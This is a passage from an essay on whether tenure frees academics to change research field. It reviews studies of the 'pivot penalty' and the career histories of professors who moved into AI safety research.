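Quach and Yu measured departures and output, so their results do not show whether anyone became more cautious or stayed closer to familiar topics. Other economists could find out by sorting the same professors' papers into topics, as Tripodi and colleagues did, but they would need to follow the people who left as well as those who stayed. If 20 of 100 professors in a department regularly try new topics and ten of those 20 move to another state, the proportion who do so in the department falls from 20% to 11%, even though the law has not changed how any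 of the professors choose topics.

Politics would complicate such a study. Klein links the campaign against tenure to wider disputes over critical race theory and diversity programs. A sociologist in Florida might drop a project on race because legislators dislike the subject rather than because the project might fail. A study of computer scientists or chemists would have less of this problem, since few legislators have strong feelings about their topics.

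Evidence from other countries is no more plentiful. Since 2012, academics in Italy have needed a national qualification to become associate or full professors, and candidates in the sciences must meet publication and citation thresholds. This gives them a reason to prefer safe topics, but it changes the conditions for promotion more than the job security of people who already have permanent posts. Many Chinese universities have changed job security itself by introducing "up or out" contracts on the American model for new lecturers. But these universities often raised pay and publication targets too, so a simple comparison of staff before and after would not isolate the effect of the contracts. Few studies of any such reform, in these countries or in the United States, seem to have measured whether academics changed research direction or took more risks.

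Britain may offer a cleaner test than any of these. Under the Education Reform Act, two lecturers hired a few weeks apart, on either side of the November 1987 cut-off, could do the same job in the same department with different protection against redundancy. Since the Act lets universities cut particular kinds of work, that difference could affect a lecturer's choice of topic. Anyone who accepted a promotion after the cut-off also lost the old protection, so a researcher would have to compare lecturers by when a university first hired them, regardless of what happened later. The lecturers' papers are now in the same databases that the large publication studies use.

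## Measurements of what it costs a researcher to change field

Tenure can help a professor change field only if the risk of losing her job is a large part of what deters her. She also loses time, citations, funding and standing by moving, and researchers have measured several of these losses. Their data mostly cover scientists in general and don't record who had tenure, so we have to infer which losses tenure would reduce.

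### Measuring how far a paper departs from earlier work

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured how far a paper moves from its author's recent work by the journals it cites. They counted how often the paper cites each journal, did the same for everything the author published in the previous three years, and compared the two sets of counts using the formula that Yu and colleagues applied to physicists' subfields. The resulting pivot score runs from 0, when the paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as the earlier work, to 1, when it cites none of the same journals.

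Suppose Brandt's papers from the past three years cite a radiology journal 40 times and a machine learning journal 30 times. Her next paper, on tumour scans, cites the radiology journal six times and the machine learning journal eight times. Treated as vectors, the two sets of counts have lengths of 50 and 10, so the paper's pivot is 1 − (40 × 6 + 30 × 8) / (50 × 10), or 0.04. Her first paper on deceptive AI cites the machine learning journal nine times and a journal new to her 12 times. These counts have a length of 15, so the pivot is 1 − (30 × 9) / (50 × 15), or 0.64.

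The measure is less reliable in computer science, where researchers publish much of their work at conferences, because databases treat each year's proceedings as a new journal. If the eight machine learning references in Brandt's tumour paper were to this year's proceedings and her earlier papers had cited last year's, the paper's pivot would be 0.52, even though she had not changed subject. Hill and colleagues checked their main result by sorting cited papers into 154 research fields instead of journals, and it held.

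### The pivot penalty

Papers have less impact the further their authors move from their earlier work. Hill and colleagues divided 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 into 20 equal groups by pivot size, and counted a paper as a hit if it was in the top 5% by citations for its field and year. The share of hits fell from 7.4% in the group with the smallest pivots to 2.2% in the group with the largest. They call this decline the pivot penalty. It appears in 143 of the 153 fields with enough papers to test, and in most fields it has grown over time. Three small branches of computing are among the ten exceptions, perhaps because of the problem with conference proceedings, but the larger branches show the penalty.

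Large pivots are common among the least cited papers but not among the most cited. Papers in the bottom tenth by citations are almost twice as likely to have a very large pivot as a very small one, while those in the top tenth are nearly three times as likely to have a very small pivot as a very large one. Stricter cut-offs, up to the top 0.1% of papers, do not reverse the pattern. This is evidence against the idea that large pivots are gambles that occasionally lead to very highly cited papers, since they would then be common in both groups.

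When an author enters a new field, defined as one of 22 broad fields, their pivot typically rises from about 0.5 to about 0.7. Hill and colleagues estimate that this increase lowers the chance of a hit by about 40%, close to the halving assumed in the earlier example of Brandt's choice between projects. A computer scientist who takes up AI safety may stay within the same broad field and see a smaller drop, while a philosopher who starts running experiments on language models would probably see a larger one.

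These figures cover only published papers, and large pivots are also harder to publish. Among 1.07 million preprints (papers that authors post online before a journal accepts them) from 2015 to 2018, nearly all of those with the smallest pivots were published within five years, but only two thirds of those with the largest were. Multiplying the 2.2% above by that two-thirds rate would mean that about 1.5% of the most distant projects become hits. The study's supplement describes this adjustment as a two-thirds reduction, but its own formula gives a reduction of one third.

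An outside reviewer of an earlier version suggested in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) that the timing of rewards might explain the penalty and that the study had neglected the benefits of pivoting. The first objection looks weak, since Hill and colleagues got similar results when they counted citations over two, five and ten years. The second is harder to answer, because citations reflect how many researchers work on a subject as well as how good a paper is, and an early paper on AI safety had few potential readers. The study compares each paper with others from the same field and year, but it defines fields broadly, so it would probably have compared such a paper with all artificial intelligence research.

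### Comparing researchers with themselves

Part of the penalty could arise because weaker researchers pivot more. Among papers published in 2010, the chance of a hit is 7.8 percentage points lower for the largest possible pivot than for no pivot. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person, the difference was 5.3 points, so about a third of the gap reflects differences between researchers.

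People also choose when to move, and may do so because their old subject is yielding less. To reduce this problem, Hill and colleagues studied 18,505 researchers who had repeatedly cited, but not written, a paper that a journal later retracted. The retraction gave them a new reason to leave their line of work. Compared with similar authors who had cited other papers from the same journal and year, they made slightly larger pivots after the retraction (by 0.037 on average), and their chance of a hit fell by 0.7 percentage points.

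If the pivots caused that whole fall, a full pivot would cause a 19-point drop, more than three times the within-person estimate, which seems too large. A retraction probably does other harm to people who relied on the paper, such as ruining half-finished projects. A smaller test with 843 psychologists who had built on findings that later failed to replicate supports this suspicion. Taken literally, its very imprecise estimate implies that a full pivot lowers the chance of a hit by 112 points, which is impossible. The retractions are good evidence that researchers who have to move do worse afterward, but they don't reliably show how much of the loss comes from moving.

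### Changing direction at different ages

A professor who waits for tenure before changing field is older when she moves, so it matters whether the citation penalty for moving grows with age. In comparisons between different researchers, the penalty for a full pivot rises slightly, from about 7.5 points ten years after their first paper to 9.6 points after thirty. When researchers are compared with themselves, the penalty appears to fall instead. Among those who had published exactly five papers in the previous three years, it was 5.0 points in the first three years of a career, 3.7 in years four to nine and 3.1 after that, though these differences are small enough to be chance. Neither comparison suggests that waiting a few years makes the penalty much larger.

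*Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found a sharper difference between early and later careers, but in the number of papers. Frequent switching was linked to publishing fewer papers only until about the twelfth year of a career. After that, the most productive tenth of physicists switched topics more often than their peers. Physicists with the most citations per paper switched less often at every stage. The paper suggests that frequent switchers look less like leaders in any one subject.

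The change in the link between switching and output seems to be explained better by the size of research groups than by job security, even though many academics have a permanent post by their twelfth year. A senior physicist with six students working on three subjects will alternate between those subjects when publishing, and the study counts each alternation as a switch. The physicist will therefore have many papers and a high switching rate without having entered a new subject.

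The study's simulation also suggests that scientists who switch topics are often returning to earlier ones. In each simulated career, the scientist builds the next paper on either the latest one or a random earlier one, and then occasionally makes a longer jump through the network of physics papers. When simulated scientists went back to an earlier paper 60% of the time, they worked on about as many topics a year as real ones. In a separate simulation, they covered a realistic number of topics over a career when they made the longer jump only 20% of the time.

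### Lost reputation and lost expertise

Researchers who change field might do worse because readers in the new field do not know them, or because they do not know the subject. If their work is good but ignored, tenure would let them carry on until it was noticed. If the work itself is worse, they also need training or skilled colleagues.

To test whether unfamiliar readers fully explain the penalty, Hill and colleagues looked at people who had published several papers in the same journal between 2005 and 2010. Each person's distant and closer papers had the same audience, so the penalty should have disappeared under this explanation. It shrank by only 26%, from 4.1 to 3.1 points for a full pivot.

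The other 74% is an imperfect measure of lost expertise. A general science journal has many audiences, and the biologists who know an author's name may skip her paper on economics. But comparing papers within one journal also hides some of the effect of weaker work, because a weaker paper is likely to appear in a lesser journal and so be left out of the comparison. These two problems bias the result in opposite directions, so it shows only that reputation is probably not the main cause.

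Patents provide a check from outside academia. Hill and colleagues measured a patent's value by the rise in the company's share price on the day it received the patent. They found that patents were worth less when inventors had moved further from their earlier inventions. Investors presumably care little about an inventor's standing among scientists.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a similar penalty among people with hardly any reputation to lose. Applicants to doctoral programmes were less likely to be admitted if they came from another discipline, and those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to become exceptional researchers. These results are consistent with a lack of training. However, the admissions penalty was about three quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline, evidence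 the study describes as only suggestive. Since a letter teaches the applicant nothing, either evaluators' doubts about outsiders are part of the barrier, or such letters go mainly to applicants who have already learned some of the subject. For an established professor like Brandt, a coauthor from the new field could vouch for her and supply the knowledge she lacks.

### The rush into COVID-19 research

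The COVID-19 pandemic gave scientists an unusually strong reason to change direction in 2020. Hill and colleagues found about 95,500 papers from that year with COVID-19 or the virus in the title or abstract. In 130 of the 154 scientific fields, at least 20 people published on the subject.

In 82% of fields, the people who moved were older than their colleagues, and in 83% their earlier work was more highly cited. They also worked in larger teams, with about 1.5 more coauthors than usual for their field, and more often with people they had never published with before. The differences in age and citations are what one would expect if job security makes it easier to move, but senior people also have better-known names, more staff and more contacts, and the study did not record who had tenure.

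Their pivots tended to be unusually large but varied widely. One researcher who had studied coronaviruses in camels and viruses in bats published a paper on how to isolate the new virus, a pivot of 0.18. Another moved from HIV and influenza vaccines to COVID-19 vaccines, a pivot of 0.51. A third, who had mostly modelled the concentration of crime in cities, wrote about forecasting the epidemic, a pivot of 0.95.

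The penalty also appeared among COVID-19 papers. Since these were too new to have many citations, Hill and colleagues judged each paper by the share of its journal's past papers that had become hits. Authors who had moved further from their earlier work published in less successful journals, whether their teams were large or small and whether or not they had new coauthors or a grant. However, the pattern appeared in only about 60% of fields for COVID-19 papers, compared with 90% for other papers that year. Some fields had only a few dozen COVID-19 papers, so chance may explain part of the difference, but editors' interest in the subject may also have made distance from earlier work matter less.

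Money played a smaller part in this than heavy government spending on the pandemic would suggest. COVID-19 papers were less likely than others to acknowledge a grant, whatever the size of the pivot. Grants take months to arrange, so many of the scientists who moved first must have relied on salaries, staff and equipment they already had. Many laboratories were also closed, which made it easier to put other projects aside.

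The pandemic shows that many established scientists will take up an urgent problem within months, even one far from their expertise, when its importance is obvious and journals want papers on it, though urgency did not make them experts. Most of what made 2020 unusual was missing from AI safety in 2014, when few academics agreed there was a problem and few journals wanted to publish on it. But newcomers to AI safety have also had more time to learn, and evidence from a crisis in which people had to write papers within weeks probably exaggerates how much researchers lose by entering a new field.

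### The price of a change of topic

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change what they work on. The National Institutes of Health sometimes set aside funds for a particular topic and invite applications. Myers compared each invitation with scientists' earlier work to estimate how far they would move from it for a given amount of money.

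Researchers mostly applied when the topic was already close to their own. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the study, being in the top 1% for similarity to the invitation had roughly 100 times as large an effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile. More money also attracted more applicants, but it mattered much less than similarity.

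According to the abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. This implies a starting point of about $330,000 a year. The published abstract says only that even a small change requires a substantial amount, so the draft's figure is best treated as a rough indication.

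Myers also estimated how productive the grants were, and found that the scientists who took up targeted topics may have been productive enough to more than offset the extra cost.

Biomedical research is expensive, and a laboratory set up for one organism or technique cannot easily switch to another. A theorist could presumably move for less. Yet during the pandemic, scientists made very large moves toward COVID-19 within a few months, often without a dedicated grant, while generous funding for ordinary topics moved them only slightly. In Myers and Tham's survey, too, larger grants did not make professors more interested in less related projects. Beliefs about a problem's importance may affect researchers' choice of topic more than funding does.

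### The costs that tenure covers

Tenure protects most against the extra risk of not being published. If an assistant professor's first papers in a new field are among the third that are never published, she may have too few publications at her tenure review, and the committee will give her little credit for what she learned. A tenured professor in the same position loses time but keeps her job.

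Losing hits threatens a professor's job less than the averages suggest. Suppose a professor publishes 15 papers in five years, each with a 5% chance of being a hit. She can expect 0.75 hits. If she publishes all 15 in a new field and her chance drops by 40%, to 3%, she can expect 0.45. Most people would have one hit or none either way, so a committee could hardly detect the difference in a single record. The loss would be more visible for a star who usually has several hits, and it would show in prizes, outside offers and the next grant, which tenure does not protect.

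Papers with large pivots are much less likely to acknowledge a grant, presumably because funders pay for the work that applicants proposed. The professors who change direction most are therefore the most likely to lack secure research funding, which tenure does not provide.

Tenure does not supply expertise either, but it gives people time to acquire it. The value of that time depends on how long the penalty lasts. Hill and colleagues compare each paper with the author's work from the previous three years, so once Brandt has published on deceptive AI for three years, further papers on it no longer count as large pivots. If her work then does as well as anyone else's, the penalty was temporary, and a secure job is well suited to getting her through it. If she remains weaker than people trained in the subject, tenure only lets her go on producing less successful work. The lower graduation rate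 of doctoral students from other disciplines suggests that some of the disadvantage can last for years, but an experienced professor may catch up faster than a student.

### Whether AI tools make it cheaper to move

AI research tools could make it easier to enter a field by helping newcomers with its literature, vocabulary, code and methods. In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this among 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedical subjects. In 2025, 35.5% of those who published had a paper in a field new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022. The 2025 figure was 23.2% higher than expected from the earlier trend.

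Average pivots also grew, reversing a slow decline since 2011. The study measured pivots by field instead of by journal, so its figures are smaller than Hill and colleagues'. The increase was clearest among senior scientists, whose average pivot rose from 0.223 to 0.256, while that of junior scientists stayed roughly flat. Yet younger scientists show more signs of using AI to write, so if AI tools alone explained the increase, juniors' pivots should have grown at least as much. Zheng and colleagues suggest that established scientists have the autonomy and resources to use AI for larger moves, while pressure over funding and promotion keeps juniors in their specialties. Job security would then play a role in the increase, but the data do not identify who had a secure job.

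It is also unclear how much of the change is due to AI. Scientists whose papers resemble AI-assisted writing were already working in more fields before 2022, although the gap has since widened. The study included only people with at least three papers in a biomedical archive between 2023 and 2025, and people selected for being productive in those years will tend to have worked in more fields during that period. The increase remained after adjusting for the number of papers, so this selection does not fully explain it. Changes in funding and in remote collaboration after the pandemic may explain some of the rest.

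*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that scientists who began drafting papers with language models cited more varied work, including books and newer, less-cited papers, which suggests the tools might help researchers change field. These scientists also published between 24% and 89% more, depending on field and background, and elaborate prose became a sign of weaker papers instead of better ones. If referees have more submissions and can no longer judge them by the writing, they may rely more on whether they recognise the author's name, which could hurt newcomers.

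AI may also benefit existing experts more than outsiders. In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) draw on a theory in which AI opens some tasks, such as data analysis in the social sciences, to people without specialist training, but concentrates others, such as those in theoretical physics, among experts. In about 117,000 papers, they found that after the release of ChatGPT each author took on a narrower range of tasks and fewer people shared each task. If Brandt ran an experiment on deceptive AI, a language model might replace a programmer, but she would still have to judge whether the system she was testing had deceived anyone or made a mistake.

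Science as a whole may not cover more topics even if individual scientists do. If ten scientists in ten different fields all start spending half their time on the same eleventh field, each has become broader, but half of all their papers are now on one subject. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and found that those using AI methods covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers, apparently because they clustered where data were plentiful. Most of their data predate language models, however, and Zheng and colleagues found that papers in major fields became more evenly spread across topics after 2022. *Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) also found that research using AI was more novel and better cited, though how much depended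 on how researchers used it.

A smaller pivot penalty for papers written since 2022 would be the clearest sign that changing field has become easier. Neither study can show this, because Zheng and colleagues did not study impact and Hill and colleagues' data end in 2020. If the penalty has shrunk, tenure could matter more than before to some researchers. In the earlier example, Brandt's project on deceptive AI had a 10% chance of success, which was too low to justify it even with tenure. If AI tools raised the chance to 20%, she would take the project only if she had tenure.

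## Career histories of academics who moved into AI safety

Several academics who moved into AI safety have described the change in essays, blog posts and interviews. These accounts, along with CVs and university profiles, give rough dates for the moves and show what people thought had held them back. If tenure freed them to change fields, the moves should come soon after it, whereas if new evidence about AI persuaded them, the moves should come at around the same time, whatever their career stage.

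This section covers nine people who held a university research post or had accepted a professorship, and whose first substantial work on AI safety (a paper, a research job or a new organization) can be roughly dated from public sources. Six first made their names in other subjects: the computer scientists Stuart Russell, Scott Aaronson, Yoshua Bengio and David Duvenaud, and the mathematicians Daniel Murfet and Jacob Tsimerman. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researchers David Krueger and Stephen Casper took up AI safety early in their careers, which makes them useful for comparison.

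The nine are a biased sample because they are prominent and all ended up in AI safety, and nobody has matched them with similar professors who did not. Most prominent professors have tenure anyway, so finding it among those who moved is weak evidence of its effect. The list also omits others who have worked on AI safety while holding university posts, such as Max Tegmark, Roger Grosse, Jacob Steinhardt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell.

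### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for his work on deep learning. He took his first big research risk long before he had a secure job, when he began studying neural networks as a graduate student in the 1980s. He told the podcast ACM ByteCast (2024) that neither his supervisor nor anyone else at his university was interested in them.

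Yoshua Bengio writes in his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that for most of his career he did not think about harmful uses of his research, because AI systems seemed so far from human abilities. From 2017 he helped write a declaration on responsible AI and led an international working group on the subject, but his own research still aimed to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately.

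He also read a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book about the danger of AI systems whose behavior does not match human intentions. He understood the argument but still believed that AI research was good for society. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and would probably work quite differently from existing systems, so designing safety measures for it seemed hard. He was glad that other people were studying the problem, but he continued his own work, which he later described as "looking the other way".

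By the end of 2019, Bengio had a secure job and a Turing Award, and a book-length case for AI safety was available to him, but he did not move into AI safety. His job was no more secure in 2023, when he changed direction, so job security cannot explain the timing. It may still have made the change easier once he wanted it.

He says he began to change his mind after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At first he looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it used language, which he had not expected for at least another ten years. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was clearly better at reasoning, although he thought OpenAI had probably changed little besides using more computing power and data. He had spent more than two years on his own method for closing the gap in reasoning. If existing methods were already closing it, human-level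 AI might be near, so he revised his forecast for it to between five and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

That spring he signed an open letter asking for caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. He read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

Bengio found this conclusion hard to accept because he had built his career and identity around the idea that his work was useful to humanity. He writes that thinking of his grandson, then 20 months old, made it impossible to ignore the risk. He gave a similar explanation three years later in Goldman (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, saying that people block out thoughts that threaten their idea of who they are, and that he had done so until he began to wonder whether his children would have a future. Tenure does not make such a conclusion easier to accept, and a long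 and successful career may well make it harder, since there is more past work to regret.

His research changed less abruptly than his opinions. In 2024 he told ACM ByteCast that he was still studying the gap between deep learning and human intelligence, but now to learn what could go wrong. He wanted methods for estimating the probability that an AI system is safe, as engineers do for bridges. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build what he calls "Scientist AI". It would make honest predictions about the world but have no goals of its own, and could act as a check on AI systems that have goals. He told Goldman that this work had made him far more optimistic.

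Bengio thus stayed in machine learning and added a topic that grew into his main one. Much of his existing knowledge remained useful, so he probably avoided a good part of the pivot penalty.

Yoshua Bengio was still a professor at Montréal in January 2026, but the money for LawZero, his AI safety nonprofit, came from outside the university. Its funders included the Gates Foundation, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute. Few professors, tenured or not, could raise such funds for a new direction.

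The essay never mentions tenure. That is only weak evidence that tenure was unimportant to him, because people who have had job security for decades may not think about what they would have done without it.

### Leave and the right to return

Three of the six established academics tried AI safety work at a company while keeping a university post. In his June 2022 blog post *OpenAI!*, Aaronson announced that he was taking a year's leave from the University of Texas at Austin to work on the theory of AI safety at OpenAI. He planned to spend 30% of his time running his quantum computing center and working with his students and postdocs, and to return to quantum computing full time afterward. He worked mostly from home in Texas.

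According to his CV, David Duvenaud worked at Anthropic from June 2023 to October 2024, leading a team of five that designed tests of whether the company's safety evaluations could be trusted. His profile at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, calls this a sabbatical. He then returned to the University of Toronto, and LawZero's page on him lists him as an associate professor there.

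Tsimerman, also at Toronto, announced in July 2026 that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety, just after receiving the Fields Medal. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* reported that he was leaving the university. But *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026) describes the move as a leave of absence, and the podcast TOE, which interviewed him ten days after the award, also calls it temporary, so he probably has the right to return.

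A right to return can make it worthwhile for an academic to try a job that she would not resign to take. Suppose Brandt can leave her university to study deceptive AI at a company. There is a 30% chance that the work will suit her, which would make the move worth 5 more to her over the rest of her career than her present job. If it doesn't suit her and she can't return, the move is worth 3 less. If she has to resign, the move is therefore worth 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so she stays. If she can take a year's leave instead, she loses only the wasted year when the work doesn't suit her, say 0.5. The move is then worth 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.15 on average, so she goes.

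Leave also helps with problems that tenure alone does not solve, since at a company Brandt would have skilled colleagues from the first day and might get access to the most advanced models. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers believe they must work in industry to study such models, although some company employees report having little more access than academics.

An assistant professor could take leave too, but would return with a tenure decision approaching and perhaps little published work from the time away. A year of unpublished work is less risky for a tenured professor. Aaronson had signed a confidentiality agreement and told his readers not to expect any proprietary information. Transformer reports that from around 2022 OpenAI and DeepMind restricted what their researchers could publish.

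The right to return is worth less to people who could easily find another job. A Fields medalist who resigned from Toronto would have no trouble getting a professorship elsewhere, and many companies in Duvenaud's field want to hire people like him. None of the three has said he would have refused to go without that right. Aaronson's arrangement is the best evidence that it mattered, since he kept up his university work throughout and intended from the start to go back.

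Academics also differ in what they do after leave. Duvenaud returned to his university but mostly changed subject. According to MATS, he now works mainly on how to keep governments and other institutions serving human interests once AI can do most human work. His CV still includes some ordinary machine learning papers from 2024 and 2025.

### Moving without a secure post

Murfet came closest to a complete switch. He was a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who worked on algebraic geometry, logic and, later, statistical learning theory. According to *Announcing Timaeus*, he became research director of Timaeus, a new AI safety organization, in 2023 while still at the university. He writes in MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)* that he left academia in early 2025 to direct Timaeus's research. That November, the University of Sydney still gave his affiliation as Melbourne when it listed him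 as a speaker at a program on the mathematics of AI safety that he had helped organize. He may have kept an honorary position, or the listing may have been out of date.

Murfet had about a year and a half to try the new work before he left his post, which gave him some of the benefits of leave without his having to take it. He could still use his expertise at Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory, a branch of his own subject, to study how neural networks develop during training. It is unclear from his profile whether his job at Melbourne was permanent. If it was, that security let him try AI safety with little risk but was not enough to make him stay.

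Krueger and Casper both worked on AI safety before joining a faculty, so neither had to change direction after getting tenure. In *Diary of a Doomer*, a series of posts about his years of arguing over AI risk, Krueger recalls that he was already working on alignment before he became a professor shortly after 2020. Casper had published on AI safety and worked with the UK's AI Security Institute before Harvard appointed him to a tenure-track post in public policy, with AI safeguards as one of his subjects. Shapira, who interviewed Casper for the podcast *Doom Debates*, describes the post as new.

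Casper's appointment is a sign that the career risk of working on alignment has fallen since it was a fringe subject. If a university hires someone to work on AI safety, papers on it count toward tenure, and avoiding the subject would be the risky choice. Tenure can free academics to work on a topic only where the tenure track discourages it, and at some universities the tenure track no longer discourages AI safety.

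Paul Christiano, one of Aaronson's undergraduate students at MIT, is an even clearer case of someone moving without tenure. He worked part-time on AI safety during his doctorate in quantum computing, then gave up quantum computing and helped start OpenAI's safety group. He made the move years before Aaronson did, when far fewer people took the subject seriously. By the time Aaronson joined OpenAI in 2022, Christiano had already left to found his own organization.

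### When they moved

Academics rarely publish the date they got tenure, so the dates in the second column of the table are estimates based on job titles and normal timetables.

| Person | Tenure | First substantial AI safety work | Kind of change | University post | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Unclear | 2003 | Took it up early in his career | Stayed at Oxford for many years | Theoretical argument about AI with harmful goals |
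| Stuart Russell | Long before he moved | By 2016 | Added topic | Stayed at Berkeley | Theoretical argument about AI that does not do what people intend |
| David Krueger | None when he began | Before about 2021 | Took it up before his first professorship | Became a professor later | Risk of human extinction |
| Scott Aaronson | Probably years before he moved | 2022 | Added topic | Part-time leave from Texas | Better AI systems, and questions he could work on |
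| Yoshua Bengio | Long before he moved | 2023 | Added topic that became his main one | Stayed at Montréal | ChatGPT and GPT-4, and his family's future |
| David Duvenaud | Probably between 2022 and 2025 | 2023 | Added topic that became his main one | Leave from Toronto, then returned | Long-standing worry; credits tenure for later work |
| Daniel Murfet | Unclear | 2023 | Added topic, then a near-complete switch | Left Melbourne in 2025 | Not given in his profile |
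| Jacob Tsimerman | Probably by about 2020 | 2025 | Added topic that became his main one | Leave from Toronto | Importance of the problem, and AI's progress in mathematics |
| Stephen Casper | None when he began | Before his first professorship | Took it up before his first professorship | Tenure-track post at Harvard | Not given in the interview |

The timing of these moves fits a response to new evidence about AI better than a response to getting tenure. Four of the six established academics began substantial work on AI safety in 2022 or 2023, even though they were at very different career stages, with Bengio having started research in 1986 and Duvenaud having become a professor in 2016. Bengio, Aaronson, Russell and Tsimerman had probably had tenure for at least several years when they moved. Duvenaud may have moved soon after getting tenure, and the date Murfet got it is unknown.

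Russell founded his Berkeley center in 2016, long after getting tenure but well before language models became impressive, so he fits neither pattern well. Bostrom had published his best-known thought experiment, about an AI that makes paperclips, in 2003, and such theoretical arguments were evidently enough to persuade a few people.

Six cases cannot show much. If each of the six had been equally likely to move in any year from 2016 to 2025, the chance that at least four moved in 2022 or 2023 would be only about 1.7%. But a cluster in any other two neighboring years would have looked just as striking, and allowing for all nine such pairs raises the chance to as much as 15%. The assumption of equal chances also makes the cluster look more surprising than it is, because AI safety had more jobs, money and researchers in 2023 than in 2016, so more people would have entered it in later years anyway.

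Krueger's recollections suggest the pattern extends beyond these six. He writes in *Diary of a Doomer* that from 2021, and more so in 2022, AI professors with at least as many years in the field as he had began coming to him with serious worries about human extinction. This is one person's impression, and he has campaigned for more concern about the subject, but he was well placed to notice because he had been having such conversations at conferences for years.

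Because the moves cluster in the same years, it is also unclear what about those years mattered. Krueger thinks most AI researchers who took up alignment after 2020 did so because its methods made language models more useful, and that fear of extinction had little to do with it. Companies were hiring, and researchers could run experiments that had been impossible before. For Aaronson, systems such as GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 made the danger more believable and gave people a way to test their ideas about it.

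The timing test has a deeper weakness, because tenure could matter a great deal without affecting when people move. Suppose ChatGPT leads 40 of 1,000 tenured computer scientists and 20 of 1,000 untenured ones to take up AI safety, all in 2023. Every move falls in the same year, so the test points to ChatGPT, even though tenure doubled the chance of moving. Bengio, who had long been free to change direction, may be an example.

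A better test would compare professors who won tenure in the two years before ChatGPT with professors due for a tenure decision in the two years after. The two groups would be close in age and have seen the same evidence at the same time. If tenure frees people to change research direction, the first group should have moved into AI safety more often in 2023. Publication lists and department websites contain most of the data, but the study would also have to include people who left for companies and those later denied tenure.

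### Tenure in their own accounts

Duvenaud is the only one of the nine known to have credited tenure directly. He did so in *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy* (2026), an 80,000 Hours podcast episode that Robert Wiblin hosted and recorded in August 2025. Duvenaud said that tenure was working exactly as it should by letting him pursue "some crazy direction that most people disagree with", even if he might have no particular expertise in it. He added that his university openly encouraged professors to use their freedom this way.

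The host had brought up tenure first, so Duvenaud's remark was less spontaneous than it may sound. They were also discussing his work on how people could gradually lose influence over their governments and economies even if AI systems did as they were told. He published a paper on this with several colleagues in January 2025, after his time at Anthropic. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, he called himself an amateur in the subject and invited historians and economists to do better. He was therefore crediting tenure with a second, larger step, away from computer science, and not necessarily with his first move into AI safety.

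*Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022) gives some idea of what had held him back before that first move. When interviewed in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT was released, he was already worried about AI and expected systems that could match people at some intellectual work within five or ten years. He estimated that he had spent 400 or 500 hours on AI safety research, but he had abandoned his projects halfway and regretted not finishing them.

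When asked about his main research at the time, he called it a "fun niche" with satisfying problems that didn't need a huge engineering team. He also guessed that status was probably his strongest motive. Job security would not have removed either reason for staying where he was. He may have said more about his career than the published transcript shows, because it leaves out some personal passages, including one where he starts to explain what he was ashamed of.

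Because Duvenaud was already convinced, new evidence explains his move less well than it explains Bengio's. This makes him the best candidate among the nine for someone whom tenure freed to change direction, but it is unclear whether he did so before or after his promotion. *David Duvenaud*, a profile by the Canadian research funder CIFAR, calls him an assistant professor but also lists awards from 2022 and describes his research as being about the risks of advanced AI. If the profile was accurate when CIFAR wrote it, he had changed direction before his promotion, but it may combine a new description of his research with an old job title. A job offer from Anthropic might also have been enough to prompt his move, with or without tenure.

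Aaronson's reasons for waiting had more to do with his reputation than his job, and tenure had not freed him from worrying about what other scientists would think. He had known about the AI safety community since about 2005 but said he kept his distance until he could point to recent advances to justify the subject to critics. He argued that hardly any research program has succeeded over decades against the opposition of mainstream science, so the best time to join a fringe subject is when it has a path to acceptance. He conceded that this reasoning might be self-serving.

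Aaronson also needed a problem he could make progress on. Some months before the move, readers of his blog asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He replied that money was not the main thing. He would need a technical question, even a small one, on which he had an unusual angle, because he had a terrible record of working on things just because he felt he should. Jan Leike of OpenAI saw the exchange and asked Aaronson whether he was serious. Christiano and others had by then used ideas from complexity theory, Aaronson's specialty, in AI safety work, so he could start with tools he already knew.

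Mathematics had also become less attractive to Tsimerman. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) reports that he expects AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He has stopped taking graduate students because he fears they would be training for careers that may not exist. He most enjoys being the first to solve a hard problem, and he doubts that the work would mean as much to him if machines always solved the problems first. According to BetaKit, he told the Toronto Star that AI safety is the most important question of our time.

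The economic models in effect treat this as a fall in the value of the safe option. In the earlier example, Brandt's safe paper was worth 1 and her project on deceptive AI only 0.6. If she came to believe that AI would soon do most research on medical scans, and that another paper of hers on scans was worth only 0.5, she would move even though her job was no more secure and her chances in the new field were no better.

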